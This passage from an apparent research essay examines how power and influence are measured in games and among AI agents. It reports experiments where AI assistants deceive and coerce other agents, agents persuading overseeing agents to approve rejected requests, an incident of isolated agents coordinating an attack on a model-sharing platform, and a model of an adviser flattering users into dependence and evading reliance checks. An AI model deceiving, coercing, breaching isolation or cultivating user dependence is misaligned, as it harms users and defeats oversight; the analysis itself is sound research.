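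Suppose two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they don't. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2 on average, so their POWER adds up to 1. If both always show heads, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 could get 1 by switching to tails, so their POWER adds up to 2 even though only one of them can win.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo found it odd that players have more total power the worse they play. TurnTrout replied that the result reflects something real, because weak players give their opponents more chances. This answer is reasonable, but the players cannot all use their chances together, so the sum of POWER is a poor measure of how well a group could do.

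Suppose each committee member gets a reward of 1 if the result is the one he prefers and 0 otherwise. In midco and TurnTrout's setup, players act independently and at the same time, so member 2 cannot react to member 1's vote. If the others vote at random, member 1 gets the result he wants unless both of them oppose him, so his POWER is 3/4. This calculation does not use the probability q, so it leaves out borrowed power.

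A version of the game with sequential moves could treat copying as part of member 2's fixed strategy. Member 1's POWER would then be (3 + q)/4, or 0.9 when q is 0.6. But he would get the same score if member 2 ignored him and happened to want what he wanted with probability (1 + q)/2. Because a follower and a like-minded colleague can raise his score equally, POWER cannot distinguish borrowed power from what Barry called luck.

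Even this version leaves out any influence over which strategy the others adopt. Suppose member 2 copies member 1 because he has spent years earning her trust. POWER includes the results of her trust but takes the trust as given, so it does not measure his ability to win or lose it. TurnTrout acknowledges that the definition also does not cover the power gained by committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken visibly tears off the steering wheel and forces the other to swerve. The definition can be applied to any set of strategies, whether or not they form an equilibrium, but it does not explain how the players came to adopt them.

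### Wanting something else

*A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) measures a player's power by how far the result would change if that player wanted something else. In its example, three allied countries, one hawkish, one dovish and one moderate, agree on a moderate policy. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. The test is to imagine that the moderate country became hawkish. If the agreement would hardly change, that country has little power.

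Their measure for player n is the average, over the other players' preferences u′, of

[ vₙ(actual preferences) − vₙ(n has u′ instead) ] / [ vₙ(everyone shares n's preferences) − vₙ(everyone has u′) ].

The function vₙ measures how much player n values the expected result, always judged by n's actual preferences. The numerator measures how much worse the result would be for n if n pursued u′ instead. The denominator measures how much worse it would be for n if the whole group switched from pursuing n's preferences to pursuing u′. The score is 0 for a player whose wishes never affect the result and 1 for a player whose wishes alone determine it.

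Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only measure that meets five conditions. Two are the scores of 0 and 1 just described. The third requires power in a lottery over games to be the average of power in the separate games, provided the whole group has equal control in each. The fourth requires the measure to reflect how large a change in preferences was needed to produce a given effect. Under the fifth, considering further hypothetical preferences must not change the score.

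Unlike POWER, Görlach and Motz's measure separates influence from luck. In one of their examples, player 1 receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, player 2 proposes to keep the whole cake, and player 1 accepts. Player 1 can expect 90% of the cake, so POWER would be 0.9 for a player who always wants cake. Their measure is zero for player 1, because the cake would go to the same people even if player 1 wanted player 2 to have it all.

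In an ordinary yes-or-no vote, a member scores 1 if changing that member's preference would change the result, and 0 otherwise. To include copying, suppose a lottery that everyone observes makes member 2 copy member 1's vote with probability q. If member 1 wants yes and the others want no, he scores q. Averaged over all combinations of preferences, his score is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2, which is the (1 + q)/2 found above. This score doesn't separate the borrowed part from the rest, so one has to subtract the score at q = 0 to find it.

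The calculation assumes the copying, but the measure is designed for players who choose how to respond. Suppose an adviser knows which of two projects is good, and a decider who considers them equally likely to be good must pick one. Both want the good project, while a bystander with no influence wants the bad one. In the equilibrium with trust, the adviser reports honestly and the decider follows the advice, so they always get the good project. If the adviser wanted the bad project and the decider knew it, she would ignore the advice and pick the good project half the time. The adviser's score is therefore (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0) = 1/2.

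The decider also scores 1/2, because an adviser who knew that she wanted the bad project would stop helping her. If she followed the adviser blindly, the adviser would score 1 and she would score 0. The adviser's power in this game is entirely borrowed, and the decider's ability to withdraw her trust halves it. This protection works only if she would notice the change in what the adviser wants. Otherwise, she would go on following, and the adviser could get the bad project every time.

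Görlach and Motz's measure can also be negative. Three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 must agree on a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 makes player 2 an offer. If player 2 refuses, players 2 and 3 bargain and settle on 0.75, halfway between their ideal points. Player 1 therefore offers 0.25, which player 2 likes just as much as 0.75, and player 2 accepts. If player 3 had been willing to accept anything in the later bargaining, player 2 could have held out for 0.5, which player 3 prefers to 0.25. Players 1 and 2 each score 0.5 and player 3 scores −0.25. Player 3's preferences move the result away from player 3's ideal point, so this influence lowers player 3's standing.

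However, a player's score depends on who else is in the game, even those who do nothing. If a bystander with no influence and an ideal point of 0.75 joins, the bargaining doesn't change, but player 3's score falls from −0.25 to −1/3 because the average now includes a third set of preferences.

### Power to favour and to harm

De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, objects that Görlach and Motz leave researchers to choose which alternative preferences are relevant. Their fifth condition weakens this objection, because it leaves only the preferences of actual players in the formula, but it also means that a bystander can change the scores. De Luca instead describes each player's attitude by the weights the player gives to everyone's payoffs. The weights can be positive, negative or zero, and only their relative sizes matter.

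De Luca then defines player i's power over player j as the share of the possible variation in j's payoff that i controls alone:

ρᵢⱼ = [ Eⱼ(i favours j) − Eⱼ(i harms j) ] / [ Eⱼ(everyone favours j) − Eⱼ(everyone harms j) ].

Eⱼ is j's expected payoff. In the numerator, the players other than i pursue their own interests. A broader version averages over all the attitudes they might have. When i and j are the same player, the formula compares pursuing one's own interest with deliberately harming oneself. De Luca shows that in an ordinary vote this version, like Görlach and Motz's measure, is 1 if the player's vote decides the result and 0 if it doesn't.

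With copying, member 1's average power over his own payoff and over each other member's payoff is (1 + q)/2. Member 2's power over his own payoff is (1 − q)/2. The numbers add little here because there are only two results, and whoever decides between them can use that power for or against anyone. The formula is more informative when power over others and power on one's own behalf differ, as in a game that De Luca uses. Each cell gives player A's payoff and then player B's.

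| | B chooses left | B chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A chooses down | 0, 2 | 2, 3 |

Up is better for A whatever B does. B therefore chooses left, and both get 1. If A wanted to minimise A's own payoff, A would choose down, B would respond with right, and A would get 2. A's payoff can range from 0 to 3, so A's power over A's own payoff is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. De Luca calls this the Self-Harm Paradox. Yet A's power over B is 2/3, because B gets 3 if A favours B and 1 if A tries to harm B. A has a lot of influence over B's payoff but cannot use it to A's own advantage, because B can foresee that a selfish A will choose up. If A could commit to down, both would be better off.

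### Which equilibrium to assume

Görlach and Motz's measure requires a single prediction for every set of preferences, so when a game has several equilibria, they let the researcher assign each a probability. In their model of a husband and wife who divide their time between paid work and the home, there are several equilibria if the two earn the same wage. The husband has more power than his wife if the researcher assumes the equilibrium in which he works full-time, perhaps because of a social convention, but they have the same power if the researcher treats all the equilibria as equally likely.

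De Luca instead considers only equilibria where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making another worse off. His reason is that the measure concerns what players can do together, though he admits that another rule might give different results. When an adviser and a decider have the same interests, his rule always selects the equilibrium in which the decider trusts the adviser, because both are better off than when the decider ignores the advice. The rule therefore excludes the case of a good adviser who is ignored.

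Assigning probabilities does not solve this problem either. In the example with two projects, suppose the decider trusts the adviser with probability p when both want the same thing, and guesses in all other cases. If both want the good project, the decider picks it with probability (1 + p)/2. If the adviser were known to want the bad one, that probability would be 1/2, so the adviser's wishes make a difference of p/2. But the denominator of Görlach and Motz's measure also depends on trust. The decider would pick the good project with probability (1 + p)/2 if everyone wanted it, and with probability (1 − p)/2 if everyone wanted the bad one. The difference is p, so the adviser's score is (p/2)/p = 1/2, whether the decider trusts the adviser one time in a hundred or always.

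## Whether influence over other AI agents improves an agent's own outcome

An agent that influences others can score well on a measure of power and still be no better off. To find out whether influence benefits the agent, researchers have to record its own outcome as well as how often others do what it wants. This is fairly easy to study with AI agents, because researchers can run the same situation thousands of times, with and without an attempt at influence.

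### Two assistants and one meeting

Smith and colleagues had pairs of AI assistants arrange a one-hour meeting between two team leads, neither of whom had authority over the other. Each assistant worked for one lead and saw only that lead's calendar. Of the eight possible slots, each lead preferred one, found one to four others acceptable, and had commitments in the rest, which made those slots undesirable. Each lead's preferred slot clashed with the other's commitments, but exactly one slot was acceptable to both, so a compromise always existed. The assistants reached a deal when both chose the same slot.

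In the baseline runs, both assistants were told to ask for the preferred slot and describe the person's preferences accurately. In the other runs, the influencer had to win its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion, while the decider's instructions stayed the same. The influencer had to be truthful when using persuasion but not when using deception. When using coercion, it could put a permanent review on the record of the decider's team lead or report the decider for misconduct.

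The influencer scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no deal. The last column of the table applies the same scale to the decider, which Smith and colleagues did not score.

| | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | Influencer's average | Decider's average, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
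| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 | 0.01 |

The influencer got its preferred slot 13 times as often with persuasion as with ordinary negotiation, but its average score did not rise. With persuasion, it scored 1 in 36.3% of runs and 0 in the 34.9% that ended without a deal. Even if it scored 0.5 in all the others, its average would be 0.363 + 0.5 × 0.288, or about 0.51. The same calculation gives at most 0.78 for deception and 0.54 for coercion, so only deception clearly raised the influencer's average. All three reduced the two sides' combined score, from 1.00 to at most 0.87 with deception, 0.65 with persuasion and 0.55 with coercion.

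The coercion result is hard to compare with the others because its runs were mistakenly limited to eight messages instead of twelve. Every coercion run without a deal reached that limit, and some might have ended in a deal with more time, so Smith and colleagues treat the measured effect as a minimum.

### The cost of holding out

In every run that ended without a deal, the influencer was still holding out for its preferred slot, as its instructions encouraged. An influencer using persuasion or deception was to hold its slot unless the situation really changed, and one using coercion could not concede. In the baseline runs, the influencer conceded almost every time. The experiment therefore tests influence combined with reluctance to concede. If all the failed persuasion runs had ended in the compromise instead, the influencer's average would have been 0.68. But a decider that expected the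 influencer to concede eventually might also have conceded less often itself.

A likely reason deception did so much better than persuasion is that the decider could not see the influencer's calendar and so could not check the influencer's claims about it. Stubbornness cannot explain the difference, because the instruction to hold out was the same for both. The score also covers only one meeting, so it leaves out whatever a dishonest assistant might lose later, when others stop believing it.

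The averages hide large differences between the three models that played the decider. The next table gives the influencer's approximate average score against each.

| Decider | Baseline | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

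Persuasion and coercion improved the influencer's outcome against two of the models but made it much worse against Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model offered a compromise in 94% of the persuasion runs but almost never accepted the influencer's preferred slot. Two of the deciders often gave way, even though refusing that slot doesn't lower a decider's score. A slot that is bad for the decider and no deal both count as 0. By Harsanyi's measure, the influencer's power therefore had no strength, apart from the threatened reviews and reports, which the score leaves out.

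The other settings provide less evidence about the influencer's own outcome. Smith and colleagues found that every model they tested could get an overseeing agent to approve requests it would otherwise have rejected. In a setting with two research agents, one tried to steer the other's project in an unproductive direction, and persuasion raised its success rate by 21 percentage points. The persuading agent gained only in the sense that it achieved a goal the researchers had given it.

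### Bargaining over a supply contract

In the scheduling experiment, only one side had instructions to influence the other, but in ordinary bargaining both sides try to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied this kind of bargaining in 9,840 negotiations between AI agents. The agents used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, all now several releases old. A seller could make a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for 60. They had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

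The table shows the buyer's average share of the joint profit when each company's most capable model in the study bargained with the others and with a copy of itself.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got a 91.4% share as a buyer facing its own copy, but only about 60% facing the other two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 37.9% from its own copy and 66.4% from Qwen3-Max. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining power depends on its opponent and its role, rather than being intrinsic.

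The figures support this, but the shares also depend on the model. Qwen3-Max gets the largest share as buyer, whichever model is selling, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-5.2. It also gets the smallest share as seller, whichever model is buying. Qwen3-Max therefore gets 91.4% when it buys from another copy of itself, because it is a strong buyer and a weak seller. A single ranking of models by bargaining power could not predict this result, since the same model is on both sides. Separate rankings for buyers and sellers would predict the results much better.

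Capability helps to some extent. GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the profit when it bought from the larger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini and earned $931 on average, compared with $680. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, was the weakest seller in the matches between companies.

Less capable models also made plain mistakes. When the weakest model from each company bargained with its own copy, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, even though the models were told not to accept one. This never happened when the most capable models faced their own copies. An agent that profits from such a mistake without causing it is lucky, in Barry's sense, and has not exercised influence.

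Instructions about patience mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent's prompt included both sides' discount factors. With a factor of 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value each round, and with 0.4 it loses 60%. In the matches between companies, the buyer's share was 80.6% when its own factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 46.1% when the factors were reversed. Swapping which of two models bought and which sold changed the buyer's share by only 7 to 18 percentage points.

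In the negotiations between copies of the same model, four factors explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that 15%. The company that made the model was not one of the four factors.

The person or firm using an agent can write any discount factor into its prompt, regardless of how much they would actually lose by waiting. Some of the agent's bargaining strength therefore comes from its instructions. Part of this strength is borrowed, because the other agent sees the announced discount factor and may concede more to an opponent that seems willing to wait.

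Persuasive language mattered less than one might expect. When Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment with numerical offers only, the broad differences between the companies' models remained, though some models' results changed. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3% without conversation, so talking had apparently been costing it money, at least when it faced a copy of itself.

Holding out also reduced the agents' combined profit here. They reached a deal in 98.9% of the main negotiations but took about three rounds on average, while fully rational players would have needed 1.25. After accounting for delay, they obtained only 66% of the available profit. An agent can therefore win a larger share by waiting and still end up with less than it would have from a quick deal.

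### Rewarding agents for influence

Some earlier research gave agents a reward for influence during training. It used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and gradually repeats those that earn more reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agent k the total reward

r = αe + βc,

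where e is the reward from the game, c is the reward for influence, and α and β are weights. The influence reward is

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

with the sum taken over every other agent j. The first probability describes what j is likely to do in situation sⱼ after k takes action aₖ. The second is the average over all the actions k might have taken instead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

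Suppose k goes left or right with equal probability, and j then goes the same way nine times out of ten. Averaged over k's choices, j is equally likely to go either way. The influence reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j ignored k, the reward would be zero. The formula thus rewards something very close to borrowed power, but it counts changes in what others do whether or not k wants them.

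Jaques and colleagues tested the idea in two games for five agents, who earned a point for each apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, so picking too many depletes the orchard. Each agent has an incentive to let the others clean or hold back. The table gives the group's total score after training.

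| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalised unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence, with each agent predicting the others' responses | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat ordinary training in both games, and each beat the earlier method in one of them. A Cleanup run suggests how influence could help. The influencer learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view.

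These scores are totals for the group, so they do not show that influencers earned more. The individual results cover only the influenced agents. In the experiment with messages, agents that were influenced more tended to collect more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues explain that listeners could ignore messages and earned reward only from the game, so they learned to respond only to messages that helped them. The correlation could also arise partly because agents that play well make better use of what others tell them.

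Lying did not benefit speakers in these games because the agents met repeatedly, and a speaker that misled its listeners would have lost its influence over them. Jaques and colleagues warn that this may not hold in one-off encounters. The scheduling experiment is consistent with that warning. The two assistants arranged only one meeting, so the decider had no chance to learn from being deceived, and deception was the only method that clearly helped the agent using it.

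The influence reward gives k a reason to keep varying its actions even after it has found a good one. In the example with left and right, suppose k finds that left is nearly always better and goes left 99% of the time. Its average influence reward falls from 0.37 to about 0.02, although j would still follow it just as reliably. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) later avoided this by measuring the influence k could have if it varied its actions, whether or not it does, which stays at 0.37 in the example.

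In one version of Van der Heiden and colleagues' method, j also receives the reward, for remaining responsive to k. They report faster learning and more frequent success in three cooperative tasks. Since the agents in those tasks share one reward, the results cannot show whether influence benefits the influencer at the expense of others.

### Steering how another agent learns

An agent can also influence what another agent learns, and so change how it behaves long afterwards. Researchers call this opponent shaping. An early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. As a LOLA agent learns, it accounts for how its own behaviour will change the other agents' next learning step. An ordinary learner chooses the strategy x that maximises its payoff V(x, y), treating the other agent's strategy y as fixed. A shaping agent maximises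 V(x, y + Δy(x)), where Δy(x) is the change that x will cause in the other agent's strategy.

Suppose agent B can share data with agent A in each round. When B shares, B loses 1 point and A gains 3. A can then return the favour, in which case A loses 1 point and B gains 2. If A treats B's behaviour as fixed, its best choice is never to return the favour. But B then learns that sharing only loses it points and stops, after which both get nothing. If A takes B's learning into account and always returns the favour, B continues to share, and in each round A gains 2 points overall and B gains 1.

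A can do even better by returning the favour only 51% of the time. B still gains an average of 0.02 points per round by sharing, so it may keep sharing, while A now averages 2.49 points. Both are better off than if B had stopped sharing, but nearly all the benefit goes to A.

A's influence clearly improves its own outcome here, but this depends entirely on how B learns. If B's experience were noisy, B might not notice such a small gain and might stop sharing anyway. B could also shape A in return by refusing to share until A returned the favour more often. A's advantage is largest when A anticipates B's learning and B does not anticipate A's.

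### Training agents to avoid another's power

An agent that relies on others may want to limit how much they can hurt it. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this. They define agent j's power over agent i as the amount by which j could lower i's expected reward by acting as harmfully as possible for one step. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. A larger λ makes the agent willing to give up more task reward to reduce that power.

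In Li and Dennis's simplest example, an agent can choose X and get 3, but the other player can reduce this to 0. Choosing Y gives the agent 2 whatever the other player does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is still worth 2, so the agent chooses Y when λ is greater than 1/3. An agent that maximised its guaranteed value would always choose Y, whereas their measure lets the designer decide how much weight to give the worst case.

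Another experiment used a cooking game in which two agents can share a nearby pot or use private pots further away. The pair can make nine soups if one agent uses the shared pot, and eight if both use their own. The shared pot is faster, but either agent can ruin a soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. With λ at 0.25, agents trained with the penalty gave up about 10% of the task reward, and the power over each of them fell by about 60%.

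In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion that subtracted 100,000 points. Agents trained only on the task left each other with average power well over 100,000, while agents trained with the penalty reduced it to less than 140. They again gave up about 10% of the task reward. A second training method, which occasionally replaced the other agent's action with a harmful one, did not reliably reduce power in this version. With λ at 0.0001, the harmful actions were too rare for the agents to learn much from them.

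Li and Dennis also found that the penalty must apply in every situation, including those that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, an agent that had just seen its partner fail would have no further reason to be careful and might trust the partner more than before.

This training reduces dependence, much as a second supplier does in Emerson's theory, but it does not make an agent harder to persuade or deceive. A partner can ruin the soup by putting the wrong ingredient in the pot, without changing anyone's mind. In these games, that ability to do harm is intrinsic capability, and using a private pot removes it. The experiments also covered only agents with a shared reward, so they do not show how much reward an agent would have to give up for safety if its partners gained from its losses.

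### Agents acting together in July 2026

Most of this evidence comes from pairs or small groups. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that could be traced to it.

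The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents can join a collective action that nobody asked them to take, and that a single agent can coordinate a noticeable part of the work. It does not show how much of this resulted from agents influencing one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test they were taking was scored. They wanted this information for their own purposes, so some might have joined without encouragement. Many were also already working on the coordinator's projects before it began to assign tasks, so its assignments may not have changed what they did.

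The number of agents that joined also does not show whether the coordinator did better than it would have done alone. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached separately, often because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information that the others could use.

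## How an adviser's power grows when use deepens reliance

The two assistants that arranged a meeting dealt with each other only once, but a person may consult the same AI adviser for years. Critics have long argued that a persuasive system can act through the people who read its answers. They were responding to "boxing", an old proposal in AI safety to let a system answer questions but give it no other way to act. The idea behind boxing is that an AI that can only give advice is safe because the person is free to ignore it.

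Oberman studies a version of this problem in which the advice itself makes the person more likely to follow later advice. For example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone. The driver could have ignored any single instruction, but it is less clear that the driver can still take back the assistant's power.

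### Two equations for reliance

Oberman represents reliance by a number ε between 0 and 1, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the adviser sends a message, m, and the person's situation, x, may change:

xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ)T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜD(· | xₜ, mₜ).

The right-hand side gives the probability of each possible next situation. With probability 1 − ε, the person does what they would have done anyway, and T₀ describes where that leads. With probability ε, they do what the message directs, and D describes where that leads.

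Reliance itself changes from round to round:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

With each message, reliance (ε) fades by a fraction δ, and the message adds a fraction η of the gap between ε and full reliance, which is 1. Messages that encourage dependence, such as flattering ones, have a high η. Suppose ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and the message has an η of 0.1. Reliance then rises to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the message had an η of 0, reliance would fall to 0.19. If every message had an η of 0.1, reliance would settle at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

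A message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person was already going to do. An assistant that praises a driver's usual route doesn't change today's trip, but the driver may be more willing to accept a different route tomorrow.

### The adviser's power and the person's power

The adviser's power is the largest departure it can cause from the person's default course, with later rounds counting for less. It is zero at ε = 0. Helpful and harmful changes count alike, and a 1% chance of a wrong turn counts the same as a 1% chance of a fatal crash.

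The person's power is the value they are guaranteed even if the adviser sends the worst messages it could. Oberman defines this value for every goal a person might have, so the measure does not depend on guesses about which goals are likely. The calculation holds ε fixed. Like Pettit's account of freedom, the measure depends on what the adviser could do, even if it behaves kindly.

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy task worth 0. Without the adviser, they always choose the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy task, the person does the hard one only when they don't follow the advice, so their guaranteed value is 1 − ε per round.

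Guaranteed value falls as reliance rises in general only if the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, with the same results. Oberman calls this assumption Echo. Under Echo, an adviser can do any harm to a person who follows its advice 50% of the time that it could do to one who follows it 30% of the time. In three-fifths of its messages, it recommends what it would have recommended to the less reliant person, and in the rest it recommends what the more reliant person would have done alone. The worst case at 50% is therefore at least as bad as at 30%.

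Without the Echo assumption, reliance can weaken an adviser. If the adviser can only say "do B" but benefits when the person does A, it does worse as the person becomes more obedient. Oberman considers Echo realistic for a language model because it can write almost any message.

### When building reliance pays

An adviser that wants high ratings from its users may or may not gain from making them dependent. Oberman assumes that the adviser chooses between two kinds of message each round. An ordinary answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A dependence-building message is slightly less useful, so it loses c of immediate approval, but raises reliance at rate η. People who rely on the adviser more second-guess it less, which adds αε to their approval in every round.

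The adviser has a discount factor γ, so it values approval in the next round at γ times approval now. One dependence-building message raises reliance by η(1 − ε) in the next round, which adds αη(1 − ε) to approval. In each later round the addition is worth γ(1 − δ) times as much as in the round before, because the adviser discounts it and reliance fades. Adding up all the later rounds and subtracting the cost gives the net gain:

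γαη(1 − ε) / [1 − γ(1 − δ)] − c.

Setting ε to zero shows how patient an adviser must be before its first such message pays. The gain is positive only if γ is greater than

γ* = c / [αη + c(1 − δ)].

Oberman's main numbers are α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The first message loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. The later approval is worth 0.19 at γ = 0.95, so sending the message is worthwhile, but only 0.09 at γ = 0.9, so the adviser does better by just answering.

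The gain shrinks as reliance grows, because there is less room to increase it further. At γ = 0.95, the gain reaches zero when 0.19(1 − ε) = 0.1, or ε ≈ 0.47. If reliance starts at zero, the adviser sends 64 dependence-building messages in a row and only ordinary answers from then on. The table shows results from the same formulas for other levels of patience.

| Discount factor | Reliance at which the adviser stops building it | Messages needed from zero |
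|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 459 |

Oberman compares this to firms that charge low prices to win customers, then raise prices once switching has become costly. The adviser similarly gives up approval early and gains more later.

If reliance faded by 10% or more per round, building it would never be worthwhile with these numbers, however patient the adviser was, because the extra approval could total at most 0.1. With slower fading, the adviser may have to keep rebuilding reliance. In one case that Oberman computed (η = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9), the adviser never stops doing so, and reliance approaches two-thirds.

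### What checks, caps and resets achieve

Suppose a regulator tests an adviser at launch and finds that people ignore it, so their reliance on it, ε, is zero. The regulator then requires that no message shift a person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. Every message will pass, because no message can shift behaviour by more than the current ε. But at γ = 0.95, reliance still climbs past 0.47. Oberman proves that the starting level of reliance alone sets no limit on the eventual loss short of losing everything.

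This check is weak because it compares each message with a level of reliance that the adviser has already raised. A regulator who measured reliance every month would notice the rise. Oberman's result is a good argument for repeated measurement, but it does not show that monitoring must always fail.

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversation. A hospital might have its doctors decide nine cases in ten before they see an AI recommendation. In the two-task example, a cap of 0.1 guarantees the person at least 0.9 per round. When one bad decision can affect every later round, Oberman's general bound on the loss of guaranteed value is ε̄/(1 − γ)², where ε̄ is the cap. At γ = 0.95, a cap of 1% limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5% gives no protection because its bound of 20 is already the most a person could lose.

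A cap still leaves the adviser with an incentive to build reliance up to the permitted level. The cap also has to stay outside the adviser's influence, and Oberman points out that the people who run the institutions behind it use AI themselves.

A periodic reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. At γ = 0.95, a dependence-building message at the start of a 15-round session loses the adviser 0.1 and brings later approval worth 0.097, so the adviser never sends one. In a 16-round session, the later approval is worth 0.102, so the adviser sends the message.

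The switch makes little difference in a 16-round session. The adviser gains from sending only one such message, which raises reliance to 1%. In a 50-round session, by the same formulas, it would send 27 messages and raise reliance to about 24%. The safe length also depends on the adviser's patience. Even an adviser that valued later rounds almost as much as the present one would need more than ten later rounds to recover the 0.1, so sessions of 11 rounds or fewer remove the incentive at any level of patience.

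Removing the incentive does not limit what an adviser could do if it built reliance for some other reason. With an η of 0.1, reliance could reach 77% by the last round of a 15-round session. Reliance could go higher if people trust the adviser from the start.

A developer can wipe the AI's memory but not the user's. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found that over five days people became more willing to take a chatbot's advice, even when it remembered nothing from earlier sessions. Keeping sessions short may not help either if people keep coming back, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggests that frequency of use is a better sign of dependence than session length. Oberman's reset works only if the user's habit of following the advice fades between sessions.

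Neither safeguard restores what a person has already lost by following the adviser. Suppose an owner would otherwise keep a family business, but the adviser recommends in every round that they sell it, and a sale is final. With reliance capped at 1%, the chance that the owner has sold is 63% after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. Resets don't help either, because the adviser can rebuild some reliance in every session and try again. An owner who stops listening after the sale regains control over future decisions but doesn't get the business back.

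The cap's bound still holds in this example, but only because it discounts the future. If keeping the business is worth 1 per round and γ is 0.95, the expected loss counted from the first day is about 3.2 out of 20. Many of the sales happen late, so discounting gives them little weight. An owner who cares as much about the business in ten years as today would find little reassurance in the bound.

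### Does the person really have no say?

The most serious objection is that, in the reliance equation, the adviser's messages move ε and the person never decides how much to rely on the advice. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, by contrast, the judge follows evidence only as far as it is worth following. Someone who catches an adviser in a lie might stop listening that day, but the equation only allows reliance to fade gradually. The model therefore describes people who don't notice their growing reliance or don't act on it, and does not show that a person who wants to withdraw would be unable to.

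Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learned to discount a consistently wrong AI only when they were told the right answers. People can also withdraw too much. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats abandoning a useful AI after seeing it make a mistake as a failure too. Oberman's equation fits best where mistakes stay hidden, as they often do with advice about careers or relationships.

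The equation also makes reliance independent of the quality of the advice. In the formal model, an ordinary helpful answer builds no reliance. But the driver in Oberman's illustration stops checking because the directions are usually right. *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, a forum post, gives around an 80% chance that good advice drives the growth of reliance rather than guarding against it. That is a personal guess, but it fits the driver's story better than the formal assumption does.

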